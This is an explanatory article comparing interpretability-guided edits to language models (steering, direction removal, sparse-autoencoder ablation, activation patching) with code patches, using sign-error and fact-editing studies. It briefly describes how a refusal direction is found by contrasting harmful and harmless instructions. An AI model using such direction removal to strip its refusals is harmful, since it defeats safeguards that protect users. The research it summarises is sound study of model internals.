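# Can interpretability-guided interventions fix specific model behaviors as precisely as a code patch?

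## What a precise fix requires, and what can be changed inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behavior and how they work together. Much of the interest in it comes from the hope of fixing unwanted behaviors. A company that finds an unwanted behavior in a language model usually trains the model further, on examples or rewards for better answers, without choosing which of the model's billions of internal numbers change. In an interpretability-guided intervention, researchers first look for the parts that the behavior depends on, then alter them directly. The natural comparison is with a programmer who finds and corrects the faulty line in a program.

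### A one-line patch and four tests

The function below, in the programming language Python, should return the larger of two positive decimal numbers typed as text.

```python
def larger(a, b):
    a_whole, a_frac = a.split(".")
    b_whole, b_frac = b.split(".")
    if int(a_whole) != int(b_whole):
        return a if int(a_whole) > int(b_whole) else b
    return a if int(a_frac) > int(b_frac) else b
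```

Given 9.11 and 9.8, it returns 9.11. The parts before the point are equal, so the last line decides, and that line turns the digits after the point into whole numbers and finds that 11 is more than 8. The patch takes out the conversion:

```diff
-    return a if int(a_frac) > int(b_frac) else b
+    return a if a_frac > b_frac else b
```

Python compares two pieces of text character by character from the left. The character 1 comes before 8, so the function now returns 9.8.

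This fix has locality, meaning that it changes only the line that held the mistake. It also has full coverage, meaning that it corrects every case of the failure, not only the reported pair. The leftmost digit at which two decimals differ always determines which is larger, so the new line correctly ranks 3.25 and 3.7 and every other pair of positive decimals. The fix has no side effects, which are changes outside the failure, because the new function still correctly ranks every positive pair that the old one did. A programmer can check all this by reading the line and following a two-sentence argument. Testing pairs one at a time could never establish it, because there are infinitely many.

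The patch passes these four tests only as long as people use the function for its intended purpose. Given −9.11 and −9.8, the old version correctly returned −9.11, because its mistake about digits happened to cancel a second mistake about minus signs. The patched version incorrectly returns −9.8. The patch would also break the function for a colleague who had been using it to sort software releases, where version 9.11 does come after version 9.8.

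Professional patches go wrong in the same ways. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, studied the change history of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, with Anthropic's Claude doing the analysis and nearly all the writing. The median security fix in the kernel changes seven lines. Fixes of all kinds averaged about 0.08 follow-up fixes each within two years, rising with size from 0.023 for changes of one or two lines to 0.35 for changes of 81 to 160 lines. Beale also cites Li and Paxson's earlier estimate, from more than 4,000 security fixes in open-source projects, that about 7% were incomplete and 5% broke something else. Of the 26 inadequate kernel fixes in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), 11 left some of the original defects in place, and the other 15 repaired the defect badly or introduced a new one. To catch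 such failures, *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) recommends that vendors test whether a security fix stops the known attack, preserves normal functions and avoids introducing new bugs.

So it would be unfair to expect a change to a neural network to be perfect when code is not. Code still has an advantage after a failure, because anyone can read the patched line and see why the function goes wrong on −9.11. That advantage has limits, since the median bug behind a kernel security fix in 2026 had been in readable source code for 4.9 years. Beale also found that from early 2026, as AI tools for finding bugs spread, kernel code more than six months old, including earlier fixes, needed fixing at about three times its historical rate. The figure of 0.08 therefore depended on how hard people were looking for bugs as well as on how good the fixes were.

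### How a transformer produces a token

Some language models have made the same mistake about 9.11 and 9.8, but nobody could open a file and find the line that caused it. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, the machine code that a computer runs. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* also compares a program's variables to neurons or combinations of neurons. But programmers can go back to the source code of a compiled program, whereas training produces a network's parameters directly, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle".

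A network does have a regular structure. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). From the tokens so far, a transformer computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Inside, each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It is the beginning of that token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two blocks, an attention block and then an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the computation in this form, leaving out a rescaling step:

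h_mid = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Blocks only add to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the sum of the contributions from the blocks so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel in which information stays unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative. This additive structure is a large part of why researchers can intervene at all, because they can subtract one component's contribution from the sum and let the model carry on.

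Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. A head assigns a weight to every position up to the current one, takes the weighted average of what it extracts from those positions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that separate parts of a head's parameters determine which positions it draws on and what it extracts from them. If a prompt asks which of two numbers is larger, whatever the model has computed at the first number's position must get to the last position, where the answer comes out, and only attention heads can carry it there.

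MLP blocks work on one position at a time, and their units are neurons. Each neuron has two fixed vectors. It multiplies the stream with the first, entry by entry, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, which in the original design replaces negative values with zero. The outcome is the neuron's activation, m. The neuron then adds its second vector, multiplied by m, to the stream. The block's whole output is therefore

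m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

with one term per neuron, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) sets it out. A typical block has about four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the division of labor: an attention head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's stream, and an MLP layer combines them into a representation of the landmark. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

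The fixed numbers here, such as each neuron's two vectors, are weights, which are set by training and are the same for every input. The values of h and m are activations, which the model computes anew for each input. A researcher can intervene on either. Overwriting an activation is like pausing a program in a debugger and changing a variable. The change affects only that run, and the researcher has to repeat it for the next one. Changing a weight is closer to editing the compiled program. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. For a neuron, that means setting its m to zero or to its average over many inputs.

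### Finding a direction

Single neurons are often the wrong thing to change, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Many interventions therefore work with directions in the space of activations, on the assumption that some concepts each correspond to a direction and that h extends further along it when the concept is more strongly present. Barez and colleagues call this assumption a useful approximation in some settings and list counterexamples to it as a general law.

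Researchers often find a direction by subtracting one average activation from another. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at a given layer and token position. They averaged the activations within each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Suppose a toy model has three numbers in its residual stream, and the averages are (5, 1, 2) for harmful instructions and (2, 1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0, 0), and dividing it by its length, 3, gives the unit vector v = (1, 0, 0). Each layer and position yields its own candidate direction, and they chose one by testing each on 32 more instructions of each kind.

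The subtraction cancels what the two sets share on average and keeps any average difference between them, including unintended ones. If the harmful instructions had also been longer, v could have partly reflected length. This direction may also not be the only one involved. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may represent the same concept in other structures that nobody has yet found, so changing one direction may not affect the whole concept.

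### Steering along a direction and removing it

Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + a·v

Here h is the original activation, h' is the new one, and a is the steering strength, which the experimenter picks. With h = (3, 4, 0), v = (1, 0, 0) and a = 2, the result is h' = (5, 4, 0). A negative a moves the activation in the direction opposite to v.

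To remove a direction, one first measures how far h extends along it and then subtracts exactly that much:

h' = h − (v·h)v

The dot product v·h multiplies the matching entries of v and h and adds the results. For the same h and v it is 3×1 + 4×0 + 0×0 = 3. Subtracting 3 times (1, 0, 0) from (3, 4, 0) leaves (0, 4, 0). The formula works only if v has length one. If v were (2, 0, 0), it would subtract 12 from the first entry and overshoot to (−9, 4, 0). Arditi and colleagues apply the operation at every layer and every token position, because later layers could add the direction back after a single removal.

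On this input, steering with a = −3 also gives (0, 4, 0), but the two operations can give different results on other inputs. For example, h = (0, 4, 0) has no component along v, so removal leaves it unchanged, while steering moves it to (−3, 4, 0). Steering at a constant strength changes every activation it is applied to by the same amount, including on inputs where nothing was wrong, so it also needs a rule for when to apply it. Removal changes only activations that have a component along v. But it removes that whole component, and because the directions for different concepts often overlap, this can affect other concepts too.

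### Sparse autoencoders and the part they miss

Subtracting averages requires knowing in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without one. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe its two layers. The encoder computes one number for each dictionary entry,

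fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

where wᵢ and bᵢ are learned and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from those numbers:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dictionary entry, with its direction dᵢ and its activation fᵢ, is a feature. Training runs the model over a large body of text, collects its activations at one place and adjusts the SAE to make this quantity small on average:

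‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activations, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The SAE could lower the second penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, so researchers either fix the length of each dᵢ at one or count that length in the penalty. After training, people or other language models name the features by looking at the text on which each one is most active.

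Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Later designs cap the number of active features or learn a threshold for each one, and they reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity. Barez and colleagues report that this has not reliably improved results in use. They also report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, which makes it harder to treat a feature as the equivalent of a line of code.

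Because the reconstruction is imperfect, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write each activation as h = ĥ + e, where e is the error, the part that the SAE fails to capture. Switching off a feature safely depends on keeping e. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, do so in four steps when they test whether sets of features matter to a task. They encode the activation, set the chosen features to zero, decode what remains, and add the original error back before the model continues. Since the decoder only adds up terms, everything else cancels and the procedure for a single feature j comes to one subtraction:

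h' = h − fⱼdⱼ

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) writes the operation in this shorter form, summed over all the features to be removed.

Take h = (3, 4, 0) again, and an SAE with no constant term b and two active features. The first feature has direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 2.5, and the second has direction (0, 1, 0) and activation 3.5. The reconstruction is (2.5, 3.5, 0) and the error is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Ablating the first feature while keeping the error gives (0.5, 4, 0). Without the error, the result would be (0, 3.5, 0), which unintentionally changes the second number. However, keeping the error leaves 0.5 in the first position, because the SAE did not attribute that part of the direction to the feature. SAEs trained with the penalty above are prone to this because the penalty pulls activations below their proper size.

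An intervention can set a feature to its average over the task instead of to zero. The average is the milder change when the feature is normally active to some degree. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the two and keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction error in all its interventions.

All three formulas specify exactly how the activation changes at the point of intervention, but every later layer then computes on the altered vector. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features across many contexts in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Removing a feature always changed the activation along one fixed direction, but few features affected the output scores in a consistent direction across contexts. Later components may also compensate for an ablation, which is one reason Barez and colleagues doubt that correctly identifying a mechanism brings reliable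 control of the behavior. No argument yet covers every case for an altered activation, as the argument about leftmost digits did for every pair of positive decimals, so researchers have to run the model on a finite set of prompts and count the results.

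## Finding where a failure arises, and whether that shows where to fix it

A programmer who sees a wrong output traces it to the line that produced it and usually fixes that line. Interpretability researchers have several tools for tracing where a model's failure arises, but experiments have often shown that the place they find is not the right place to fix it.

A wrong sign in a long calculation is a convenient test case, because the failure is a single token. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, follow one such case through Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. The model had to compute the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, which is a sum of four terms whose signs alternate. It wrote

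−3·det(A₁₁) − (−4)·det(A₁₂) − (−4)·det(A₁₃) − (−3)·det(A₁₄)

where the minus before the third term should be a plus. All the arithmetic after that was correct, and it gave 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323. With the right sign, the third term is −120 and the answer is 83.

To study the error, the researchers feed the model its own solution, stopping just before the wrong sign. They then measure the lead, which is the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. Each logit of lead multiplies the odds of the written sign over the other by about 2.7.

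### Reading the sign off the residual stream

The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream after every layer, skipping the remaining layers. In the determinant example, minus led by 4.82 before any layer had run. It then fell behind through the middle of the network and took the lead for good only after about 95% of the layers.

The early lead for minus came from the token before the sign, a pair of closing brackets, and not from the problem. Qwen's embedding of that token favors minus by 4.87 logits when multiplied by the final matrix, and correct solutions start with the same lead. In 28 of Qwen's determinant errors, the lead was largest at this starting point, so a search for the biggest lead would have picked a point where no computation had happened. The logit lens shows when a token becomes readable in the residual stream, but not which component put it there.

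Direct logit attribution assigns the credit. Because the residual stream is a sum of contributions, the lead is one too, once one holds the final rescaling factor fixed:

lead = d·c₀ + d·c₁ + d·c₂ + …

Here c₀ is the original token vector, each other c is the output of one component, and d is the final matrix's row for the written sign minus its row for the other sign. The split is exact, but it counts only what a component adds directly to the scores, so it leaves out any effect a head has through information that a later MLP block uses.

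Agarwal and colleagues found that direct credit can understate or overstate a component's effect. Some late attention heads in Google's Gemma-3-27B had almost no direct credit on calculus problems, yet zeroing a single one of them moved the lead by about half a logit. One head in Microsoft's Phi-4 had 3.99 logits of direct credit, more than any MLP layer in that model, but zeroing it lowered the lead by only 0.23, and that effect disappeared when they repeated the test.

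### Changing a component and running the model again

Ablation measures a component's total effect, including whatever later layers do in response. But damage almost anywhere can change an output, so the size of the effect means little without a control. On 21 calculus errors by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, Agarwal and colleagues removed one direction from five late MLP layers at once, and the average lead of the wrong sign fell from 14.61 to 7.52 logits. Removing it from 40 random sets of five layers lowered the lead by 0.29 on average and by 0.96 at most. In Phi-4, on determinants, the chosen layers lowered the lead by 0.19 and the random sets lowered it by 2.70. Without the random sets, a researcher who saw a two-logit drop in Phi-4 could easily have mistaken it for evidence that the error arose in the ablated layers.

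In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from a run where the model gives the right output into a run where it doesn't, then check whether the right output returns. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a version called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigns Seattle a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at one token, over a few neighboring layers, and measure how much of the probability comes back. A large recovery shows that those activations carry enough information about the fact to change the answer.

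The result also depends on what else differs between the two runs. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the output of a late Llama layer over correct determinant solutions and copied it into 189 incorrect ones, which changed 27 signs. When they averaged only over correct solutions with the same sign as the error, 8 signs changed, and the wrong sign's average lead grew. Most of the apparent repair came from the mix of plus and minus signs among the correct solutions and had little to do with their being correct.

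Ablation and patching need a separate run for every component, which is slow when a sparse autoencoder has millions of features. Gradient attribution estimates all the effects from one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how an output responds to small changes inside the network. Call the output F and its gradient at the activation g. Setting feature j to zero changes the activation by −fⱼdⱼ, so the output changes by roughly

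ΔF ≈ −fⱼ(dⱼ·g)

or minus the feature's activation times the gradient along its direction. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* reports that the estimate had the right sign for 91–97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect. Predictions from how the output varied with the feature across ordinary prompts had the right sign in only 17–35%. In one illustration, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The feature that a standard ranking put first had almost no effect when ablated, while ablating the 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403.

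Gradient attribution estimates the effect of an ablation from the slope at one point, so it can be wrong when the ablation moves far from that point. Suppose the later layers turn some quantity x into max(0, x − 2), and x is 5. The output is 3 and the slope is 1, so gradient attribution predicts that setting x to 0 will lower the output by 5, but the output falls by only 3. The method is therefore good for drawing up a shortlist, which researchers can then check by ablation.

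### Later layers that make up for a loss

Even a well-controlled ablation can make an important component look minor, because later layers can compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less.

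Together, these two reactions restored about 70% of the lost logits when the ablated layer was near the middle of the network. If such a layer adds 3 logits to the right answer, ablating it may lower the final score by only 0.9. This is called self-repair. The model did this even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that had earlier been suggested as the cause. McGrath and colleagues offered other possible causes but did not test them.

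Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of the previous layer's contribution even when nothing had been removed, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. The cosine similarity between neighboring contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added to the missing direction instead. They suspect that this cancellation is why steering often requires very large strengths, but they did not test the idea.

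An intervention at the right place in a transformer can fail because the rest of the network restores what the intervention removed. This differs from ordinary code, where no other line takes over the function of a faulty line that a programmer deletes.

### Editing a fact away from where it is stored

Hase and colleagues tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps with changing it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, completed correctly, and used causal tracing to score how much each layer carried each fact. Then they used ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing one MLP weight matrix, to make the model give a false answer, and repeated this at several layers. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best at the layers with high scores.

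Edits were not more successful where tracing scores were higher. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised that to 94.8%.

This comparison left little failure for tracing to predict, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and editing with other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

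They suggest that a fact builds up over many layers, and that a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing finds where the model carries the fact, which may not be the best place to change it. The experiments tested changes to weights, using short factual prompts and two models that are now very old, GPT-J and GPT2-XL.

### Sign errors in five models

Agarwal and colleagues asked the same question about changes to activations. They used Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, all far behind the best models of late 2026. The models computed 4×4 determinants and solved calculus problems using integration by parts, which introduces a new minus sign with each use. AI judges, with humans reviewing doubtful cases, kept a wrong answer only if the first wrong value had the right size but the wrong sign. Together with correct solutions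 added for comparison, this gave 3,253 cases.

The researchers used 1,000 cases to choose layers and set up the tests, and held out the other 2,253 for testing. Before looking at any held-out result for a model, they recorded predictions for it with numerical pass marks. In the main scorecard, 23 of 29 predictions passed. Four of the six failures were near misses on Gemma, where the layers the researchers had committed to were not the strongest. For Phi-4, three of the six passing predictions were that an intervention would fail. Llama's integration task had a separate plan, and the results met 11 of its 12 pass marks.

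The wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 72–97% of determinant errors and 70–100% of integration errors, depending on the model, excluding cases where the final lead was too weak to interpret. Correct signs mostly peaked late too, so the late peak is common to writing signs in general. Direct logit attribution pointed to two or three late MLP layers per model. In Qwen, two of them pushed toward minus even when the model wrote plus. In Llama, the last layer pushed toward whichever sign was already ahead.

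These layers were not necessarily essential individually. Outside Llama, removing the sign direction from a single layer lowered the average lead on held-out errors by at most 0.63 logits. Removing it from five layers at once lowered the lead by 2.52 logits on Qwen's determinants, as expected when several layers contribute the same signal.

For the main test, they built a direction v from the model's weights by subtracting the final matrix's row for plus from its row for minus, adjusting for the final rescaling step and setting the length to one. At two late layers, they replaced the MLP output c with

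c' = c − α(v·c)v

With α = 1, this removes the output's component along the direction. With α = 3, it reverses and doubles that component, so a push of 2 toward minus becomes a push of 4 toward plus. The table gives the results for α = 3, with both batches of cases combined.

| Model and task | Minus signs changed in wrong solutions | Correct minus signs broken | Correct plus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
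| Gemma, determinants | 33 of 84 (39%) | 74 of 126 (59%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Gemma, integration | 33 of 61 (54%) | 64 of 175 (37%) | 0 of 25 |
| Mistral, determinants | 62 of 185 (34%) | 92 of 147 (63%) | 42 of 53 (79%) |
| Mistral, integration | 69 of 91 (76%) | 86 of 114 (75%) | 79 of 85 (93%) |
| Phi-4, determinants | 6 of 173 (3%) | 2 of 176 (1%) | 1 of 23 (4%) |
| Phi-4, integration | 4 of 108 (4%) | 0 of 130 | 0 of 66 |
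| Llama, determinants | 42 of 121 (35%) | 131 of 138 (95%) | 0 of 72 |
| Llama, integration | 21 of 26 (81%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 0 of 46 |
| Qwen, determinants | 11 of 39 (28%) | 66 of 159 (42%) | 0 of 29 |
| Qwen, integration | 13 of 35 (37%) | 0 of 50 | no cases |

The subtraction changed 13 of 14 signs in Llama's held-out integration errors. A random direction of the same size changed only one sign across all 923 wrong solutions in the table. So the direction controls the sign in four of the five models.

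The subtraction does not correct the mistake, however. In Llama, it broke nearly every minus sign that had been right. Excluding Phi-4, it broke correct minus signs at a clearly higher rate than it changed minus signs in wrong solutions in five of the eight rows, and at about the same rate in a sixth. Qwen's integration problems are the most encouraging exception, with 13 signs changed and none of 50 correct ones broken, but Qwen never wrote a plus at that point, so nobody could check for damage to plus signs. Even in wrong solutions, some changes did harm, since the minus that flipped had been correct in 9 of Llama's 42 determinant cases.

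This is unsurprising because the direction is the difference between the output rows for two tokens, and nothing in it distinguishes a correct minus from an incorrect one. Qwen got the determinant wrong because it made a mistake with the alternating signs, and the late layers turn the result of that mistake into a token. Copying in activations from correct solutions at those layers repaired almost nothing once the signs matched, which suggests that the layers do much the same thing in right and wrong solutions. The intervention is like editing the line of code that prints the sign and leaving the faulty calculation unchanged.

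The test was also easier than real use would be. Agarwal and colleagues intervened at the one token where they already knew the sign was wrong, and counted the intervention as a success if the other sign scored higher. They could not check at scale whether the whole solution was then correct, because the models often did not finish with a readable answer when the intervention was strong.

The subtraction fixed hardly any of Phi-4's errors, although 97% of the model's determinant errors and all of its integration errors peaked late. It lowered the wrong sign's lead by an average of 8.8 logits on determinants and 14.9 on integration, but the lead started much larger in Phi-4 than in most of the other models, where it was typically 5.5 to 7.5 logits. Phi-4's median lead on determinants was 17.8 logits in the first batch, and its lead was 28 or more in most integration cases.

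The push toward the wrong sign was also more spread out, coming from about fifteen late MLP layers. Replacing the outputs of the top fifteen with their averages lowered the determinant lead by only 1.34 logits, although those averages may have favored minus. The canceling between neighboring layers that Patrawala and colleagues describe cannot explain the small drop, since they found none in the Phi models.

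Agarwal and colleagues also propose that subtraction changes the sign more easily in layers with a fixed push toward minus than in layers that amplify whichever sign is already ahead, but their counts do not support this. Llama is the clearest amplifier and Qwen has the clearest fixed push, yet a larger share of Llama's signs changed on both tasks.

A rough calculation suggests that the spread matters most. Suppose the two edited layers supply a share s of the lead and later layers do not react. Subtracting α times their contribution leaves 1 − αs of the lead, so with α = 3 the lead changes sign only if s is more than a third. In Phi-4, the two layers accounted for 19% of the MLP layers' positive credit on determinants and 26% on integration, and attention also supplied part of the lead. The strongest standard edit left a little over half of the original lead.

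On this view, Phi-4's errors were well localized only in the sense that they peaked late. Agarwal and colleagues write that a localization map cannot show a model's resistance. But the model's ordinary output scores show the size of the lead, and direct logit attribution had already shown how little of that lead came from the two layers.

Stronger interventions did eventually change some signs. Subtracting twelve times the direction at a single layer changed 12 of 57 determinant signs, and doing so at a different layer changed 29 of 40 integration signs. The researchers then set the strength for each case using its measured response, which nobody would know in ordinary use. This changed 5 of 10 determinant signs and 2 of 6 integration signs.

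## Choosing the unit to change: neurons, features or directions

Subtracting the sign direction from Llama's late layers broke almost every correct minus sign, because the model writes correct and incorrect minus signs along the same direction. Programmers have a similar problem when they edit a shared function for one caller and change it for the others too, but they can search the code for every caller and give one its own copy. A researcher working on a network must first decide what counts as a part. The main candidates are neurons, SAE features and directions, and any of them can have more than one use.

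### Overlapping concepts

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In the best-known example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If that neuron had caused a mistake about cats, switching it off could also have changed how the model recognized cars.

The usual explanation has been superposition. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a model representing more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a space with thousands of dimensions can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in magnitude. The overlap does little harm if few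 concepts are present at once. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, this sparsity means a model can recover which combination of concepts produced a given activation.

Overlap does cause trouble for anyone who wants to remove one concept and leave the others alone. Take h = (3, 4, 0) and v = (1, 0, 0) again, and suppose that the model represents a second concept along u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The reading along u is 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5.0. Removing v leaves (0, 4, 0), and the reading along u falls to 3.2, although nobody meant to touch the second concept. In general, removing v changes the reading along u by

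−(v·h)(v·u)

which here is −3 × 0.6 = −1.8.

The activation (3, 4, 0) is exactly five times u, so it may represent only the second concept. The reading of 3 along v would then come entirely from the overlap between the two directions, and the removal would have damaged the second concept to delete a first one that was never present.

With an overlap of 0.016 instead of 0.6, the same removal would lower the reading along u by only about 0.05. But it would slightly shift the readings of a great many other concepts too. Related concepts probably overlap more than random directions do. How much the behavior changes also depends on the later layers, which may not respond in proportion to the shift.

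### What sparse autoencoders were meant to solve

An SAE could avoid the mistake in this example. Suppose its dictionary contains just v and u. The only way to rebuild (3, 4, 0) is with five times u and zero times v, so an accurate SAE leaves the feature for v inactive, and ablating that feature correctly changes nothing. A real dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions, so there are many ways to rebuild the same activation. The sparsity penalty favors those that use few active features, and researchers hope these features match the concepts the model was using. If they did, each feature would have a single purpose, and a researcher could switch off the faulty one.

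Chanin and colleagues found that sparsity can also work against this goal. The word "short" starts with S, so ideally an SAE would activate two features for it, "short" and "starts with S". If their directions are perpendicular and each has an activation of 1, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. But the SAE can instead learn a single feature that points along the sum of the two directions. This feature needs an activation of √2 if its direction has length one, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ and the reconstruction is still perfect. The SAE then leaves "starts with S" inactive on this word. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

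They reproduced it with four artificial concepts. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged the two directions into one feature and left a gap in the more general feature.

The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B. A feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S" was inactive on "short", while a feature for the word itself was active. Ablating the word's feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed the word feature's component along the "starts with S" direction, ablating the rest no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released.

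A fix that switches off "starts with S" would therefore miss "short". Also switching off the feature for "short" would correct this but could remove the word's meaning. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main feature catches seven of ten cases and other features absorb the remaining three, so a fix that used only the main feature would cover at most 70%. Smaller gaps are easy to overlook. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes a feature that misses an arbitrary 5% of the words starting with S. A researcher who checked 30 random S words would have about a one in five chance of seeing no gap.

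Larger dictionaries do not solve the problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE may learn six features, one for each color and one for each shape. A larger one may learn nine, one for each combination, because a blue square then activates one feature instead of two. With the larger dictionary, removing "square" would mean ablating three features, each of which also carries a color.

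To see whether real SAEs do this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. A feature for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers also moved features between SAEs of different sizes trained on GPT-2. Some features from a larger SAE improved a smaller one's reconstruction by adding information it had missed, while others duplicated what it already had. They recommend choosing the size that suits the task. This is sensible, but it means that the number of features that seem to cause a failure depends partly on the SAE size the researcher chose.

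### Features that change from one training run to the next

Even when the size is fixed, the random starting point affects which features an SAE learns. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two SAEs trained on Llama-3-8B shared only 30% of their features. This mismatch might not matter much for a fix if ablating a feature in one SAE had the same effect as ablating its nearest counterpart in the other.

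Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. For each of three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five SAEs from different random starting points, or seeds. Li then sampled 128 features from each SAE and paired each one with its counterpart in the other four, matching them by direction. This gave 2,560 pairs per combination. Li ablated the two features of a pair separately and recorded the resulting changes in the network's output, δ and δ′, on 500 images that the SAEs had not trained on. A pair passed if

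Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

so the difference between the two effects could be at most half the size of the first effect.

In DINOv2's sixth layer, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% in SigLIP's eleventh layer and 70% in DINOv2's eleventh layer, where the dictionary was half as large. No pair passed when Li shuffled the counterparts among the features, so the passes were not due to chance. But similar directions did not guarantee similar effects. In the sixth layer, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder directions both agreed closely still failed.

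Few of the failures occurred because a missing feature had split into several. When Li replaced the counterpart with a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE, the number of passing pairs in the sixth layer rose only from 304 to 345. The SAEs with the worst result had an average of 552 features active at once, which is not very sparse, and all of them were trained on only 4,000 images. SAEs trained on language models with far more data might agree more often.

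Delisle and Tan found one reason why SAEs trained on the same language model with different seeds learn different features, and it affects the features a researcher would be most likely to choose. Some activations contain a few enormous values. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, 70–99.9% of the variance in the activations lay along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild this direction with one feature, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Different seeds produce different sets of features. Ablating one feature from a set that relies on cancellation breaks the cancellation, which can damage the model's predictions and make the feature look important.

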